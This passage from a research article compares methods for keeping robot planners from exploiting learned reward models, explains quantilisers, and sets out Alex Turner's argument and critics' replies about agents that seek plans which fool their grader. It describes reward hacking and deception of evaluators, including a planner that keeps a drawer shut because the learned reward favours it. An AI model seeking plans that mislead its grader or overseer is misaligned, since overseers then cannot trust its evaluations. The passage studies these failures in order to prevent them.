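These results describe the worst case, and real errors may not follow that pattern. At 2,042 states from the experiments, a planner that knew the true error spread and followed this rule never did worse than one using equal weights. Hard search gained more on average in ten of thirteen settings, but it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations at its worst state. A robot that plans at every step has many chances to reach such a state. The bound covers only how plans are selected at each step, not what happens beyond the planning horizon.

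### Comparing the remedies

The table shows the true return for several remedies. The ensemble methods use hard search, and calibrated search sets its own temperature.

| Method | Cheetah | Drawer, synthetic labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy, no search | 412 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Hard search, no remedy | 262 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Gentle search | 480 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
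| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Chi-squared weights, average of five models | 485 | 538 | 219 | 360 |
| Calibrated search | 357 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

The cautious ensemble subtracts the disagreement among five reward models from their average score. It worked well on the drawer task with synthetic labels, where the arm had moved to places that the models rated differently, but it hardly helped with human labels, because the models shared the same mistakes. Across the tasks, their disagreement understated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

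Gentler search and chi-squared weights both limit how far the planner moves from the copied policy's plans. When the planner moved the same distance, chi-squared weights gave about the same true return as ordinary weights, so their main effect is to keep it closer to those plans. The designer still has to choose the temperature, and a setting that suits the cheetah task can be too aggressive for the drawer task.

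Calibrated search measures the error spread instead of guessing it. Someone ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, and the planner notes the share $c$ on which the reward model agrees. Under a normal distribution, the correlation between learned and true scores is

$$\hat\rho = \sin\!\left(\pi\left(c-\tfrac12\right)\right).$$

Agreement on 75 of the 100 pairs gives a correlation of 0.71, and the planner searches moderately. Agreement on 50 gives a correlation of zero, and the planner does not search. On the drawer task with human labels, all five calibrations turned search off, so the result matches the plain average of the noisy plans. Calibration prevented the severe failure there by leaving the learned reward unused, but the copied policy alone would have done slightly better.

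A program that knew the true returns ranked the pairs for the table. When the person who had labelled the training data ranked them instead, the planner relied too heavily on the reward model and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, it opened the drawer in all 10. People called about 70% of these pairs ties, so the remaining pairs were the easy ones. After a correction for ties, the original labeller's rankings also led to success in all 10 runs.

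New labels reduce the reward model's errors directly. Bakshi and Bose trained a reward model on 250 synthetic comparisons, let the planner search against it, and collected another 250 comparisons on the resulting behaviour. Hard search on the drawer task then scored 834 instead of 504. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the score to 975, above the copied policy and about level with using 2,000 labels collected in advance. As in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the timing of the comparisons mattered.

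Optimism about uncertain plans worsened results when the reward was learned. A planner modelled on UBP2, which added the models' disagreement to each plan's score, did best with the true reward but never completed the plate task with a learned one.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor proposed a more general way to limit search in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the research institute where Taylor worked, the expected harm from relying on a quantiliser that uses the top 10% is at most 10 times that from relying on the base distribution, and at most 100 times for the top 1%. These limits hold because a quantiliser never makes an action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it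 is under the base distribution.

Suppose the household carries its plates one at a time on 98% of evenings, stacks them on 1.9%, and absent-mindedly throws them away on 0.1%. The robot ranks these actions using the formula without the plate term, so throwing the plates away comes first and stacking them comes second.

| Agent | Singly | Stack | Bin | Expected true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the household | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 6.6 |
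| Picks from the top 10% | 80% | 19% | 1% | 5.7 |
| Picks from the top 1% | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.65 |
| Maximises | 0% | 0% | 100% | −20.5 |

Quantilising limits the damage from the bad formula, but copying the household would be better still. Quantilising would do better than copying if the formula were good. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) states the method's assumption that people may forget to mention a failure in the reward function but should rarely commit it themselves. Here, the household forgot the plate term but almost never throws its plates away.

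The bound applies to one decision. If the robot quantilises each of ten successive steps separately, using the top 10% each time, it could make a harmful sequence up to ten billion times as likely. Quantilising whole plans avoids this, but most robots plan again after every step. MIRI reports that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

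The base distribution is another difficulty. A model that predicts the household almost perfectly would assign nearly all the probability to one next action, leaving the robot little to choose from. A less accurate model would offer more options, but some would be things no person would do. *Quantilization* describes the quantiliser more as a theoretical tool than a practical design.

Quantilising resembles Bakshi and Bose's rule, with the copied policy's noisy plans as the base distribution. They differ in what the designer assumes about the errors. Taylor showed that quantilising gives the best worst-case result when the designer assumes a limit only on the average size of the errors under the base distribution. Chi-squared weighting is best when the limit is on their spread.

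### Should an agent aim at high evaluations?

Limiting the search treats the evaluator as something the planner must not push too hard. In 2022 Alex Turner argued against building agents that push on an evaluator in the first place. He considers designs with an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them, and reasons as follows:

1. The designer trains the actor to want plans that the grader scores highly.
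2. An actor with this aim gains as much from a plan that fools the grader as from a plan that is really good.
3. Among all the plans a capable actor could propose, some would fool any grader that people can realistically build. Turner was about 95% confident that people would not train a grader that is secure against an actor as intelligent as itself.
4. The better the actor becomes at its task, the more reliably it finds those plans.

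He concludes that designers should give up on motivating agents with a grader's output. His argument is about what motivates the trained agent, so it doesn't rule out grading an agent's behaviour during training. It also doesn't depend on physical tampering. Even if the grader were a calculation of what some wise person would say about the plan, the actor would still look for plans that mislead this imagined person.

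Turner contrasts two imaginary children. One wants to do whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard, so he has a reason to deceive her. The other wants to work hard, and he evaluates his options only to find a way of doing so. He would drop a plan if he noticed that it only seemed like hard work.

Critics object that any planner must rank plans somehow, and that an agent with its own values will rank them by those values. If the values are slightly wrong, the agent will choose plans that exploit the error. The second child might have learned to value difficult work instead of education, and could then enrol in harder and harder courses while his grades fell. A designer who tries to make an agent value intact plates faces the same risk as one who builds a grader for them.

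Turner replies that an agent uses its values to direct its search and does not search for mistakes in them. An agent that can reflect on its own thinking would avoid thoughts likely to mislead it, as a person avoids a persuasive swindler. He also thinks the values need not be perfect, because they influence many separate decisions and are not the target of a search for extreme cases. The critics respond with the example of an agent that wants diamonds and discovers a cheaper way to make them that leaves some impurities. The agent has to decide whether the products still count as diamonds, and its desire for more diamonds favours counting them.

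Considering only a few plans does not fully solve the problem either, because safety then depends on how the agent generates them. The third premise may also demand too much of the grader, which needs to be robust only to the plans that this particular actor can find. This is easier when the set of possible actions is small, but harder for agents that choose by an overseer's approval, as in MONA, if their actions include long written arguments.

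The drawer experiments support part of each position. MPPI doesn't model its reward model or try to fool it. It only draws 256 random variations and favours the highest scores, and that was enough to keep the drawer shut. Selection alone can therefore exploit an evaluator, as the critics say, whatever the agent wants. The experiments also support Turner's advice against searching every possible plan for the highest score, since the planner did better when it stayed close to familiar behaviour. They can't test his main proposal, because MPPI can't detect that a plan's high score is a mistake. A robot that could detect this would need another source of information about the plates, one that is right where the reward model is wrong.
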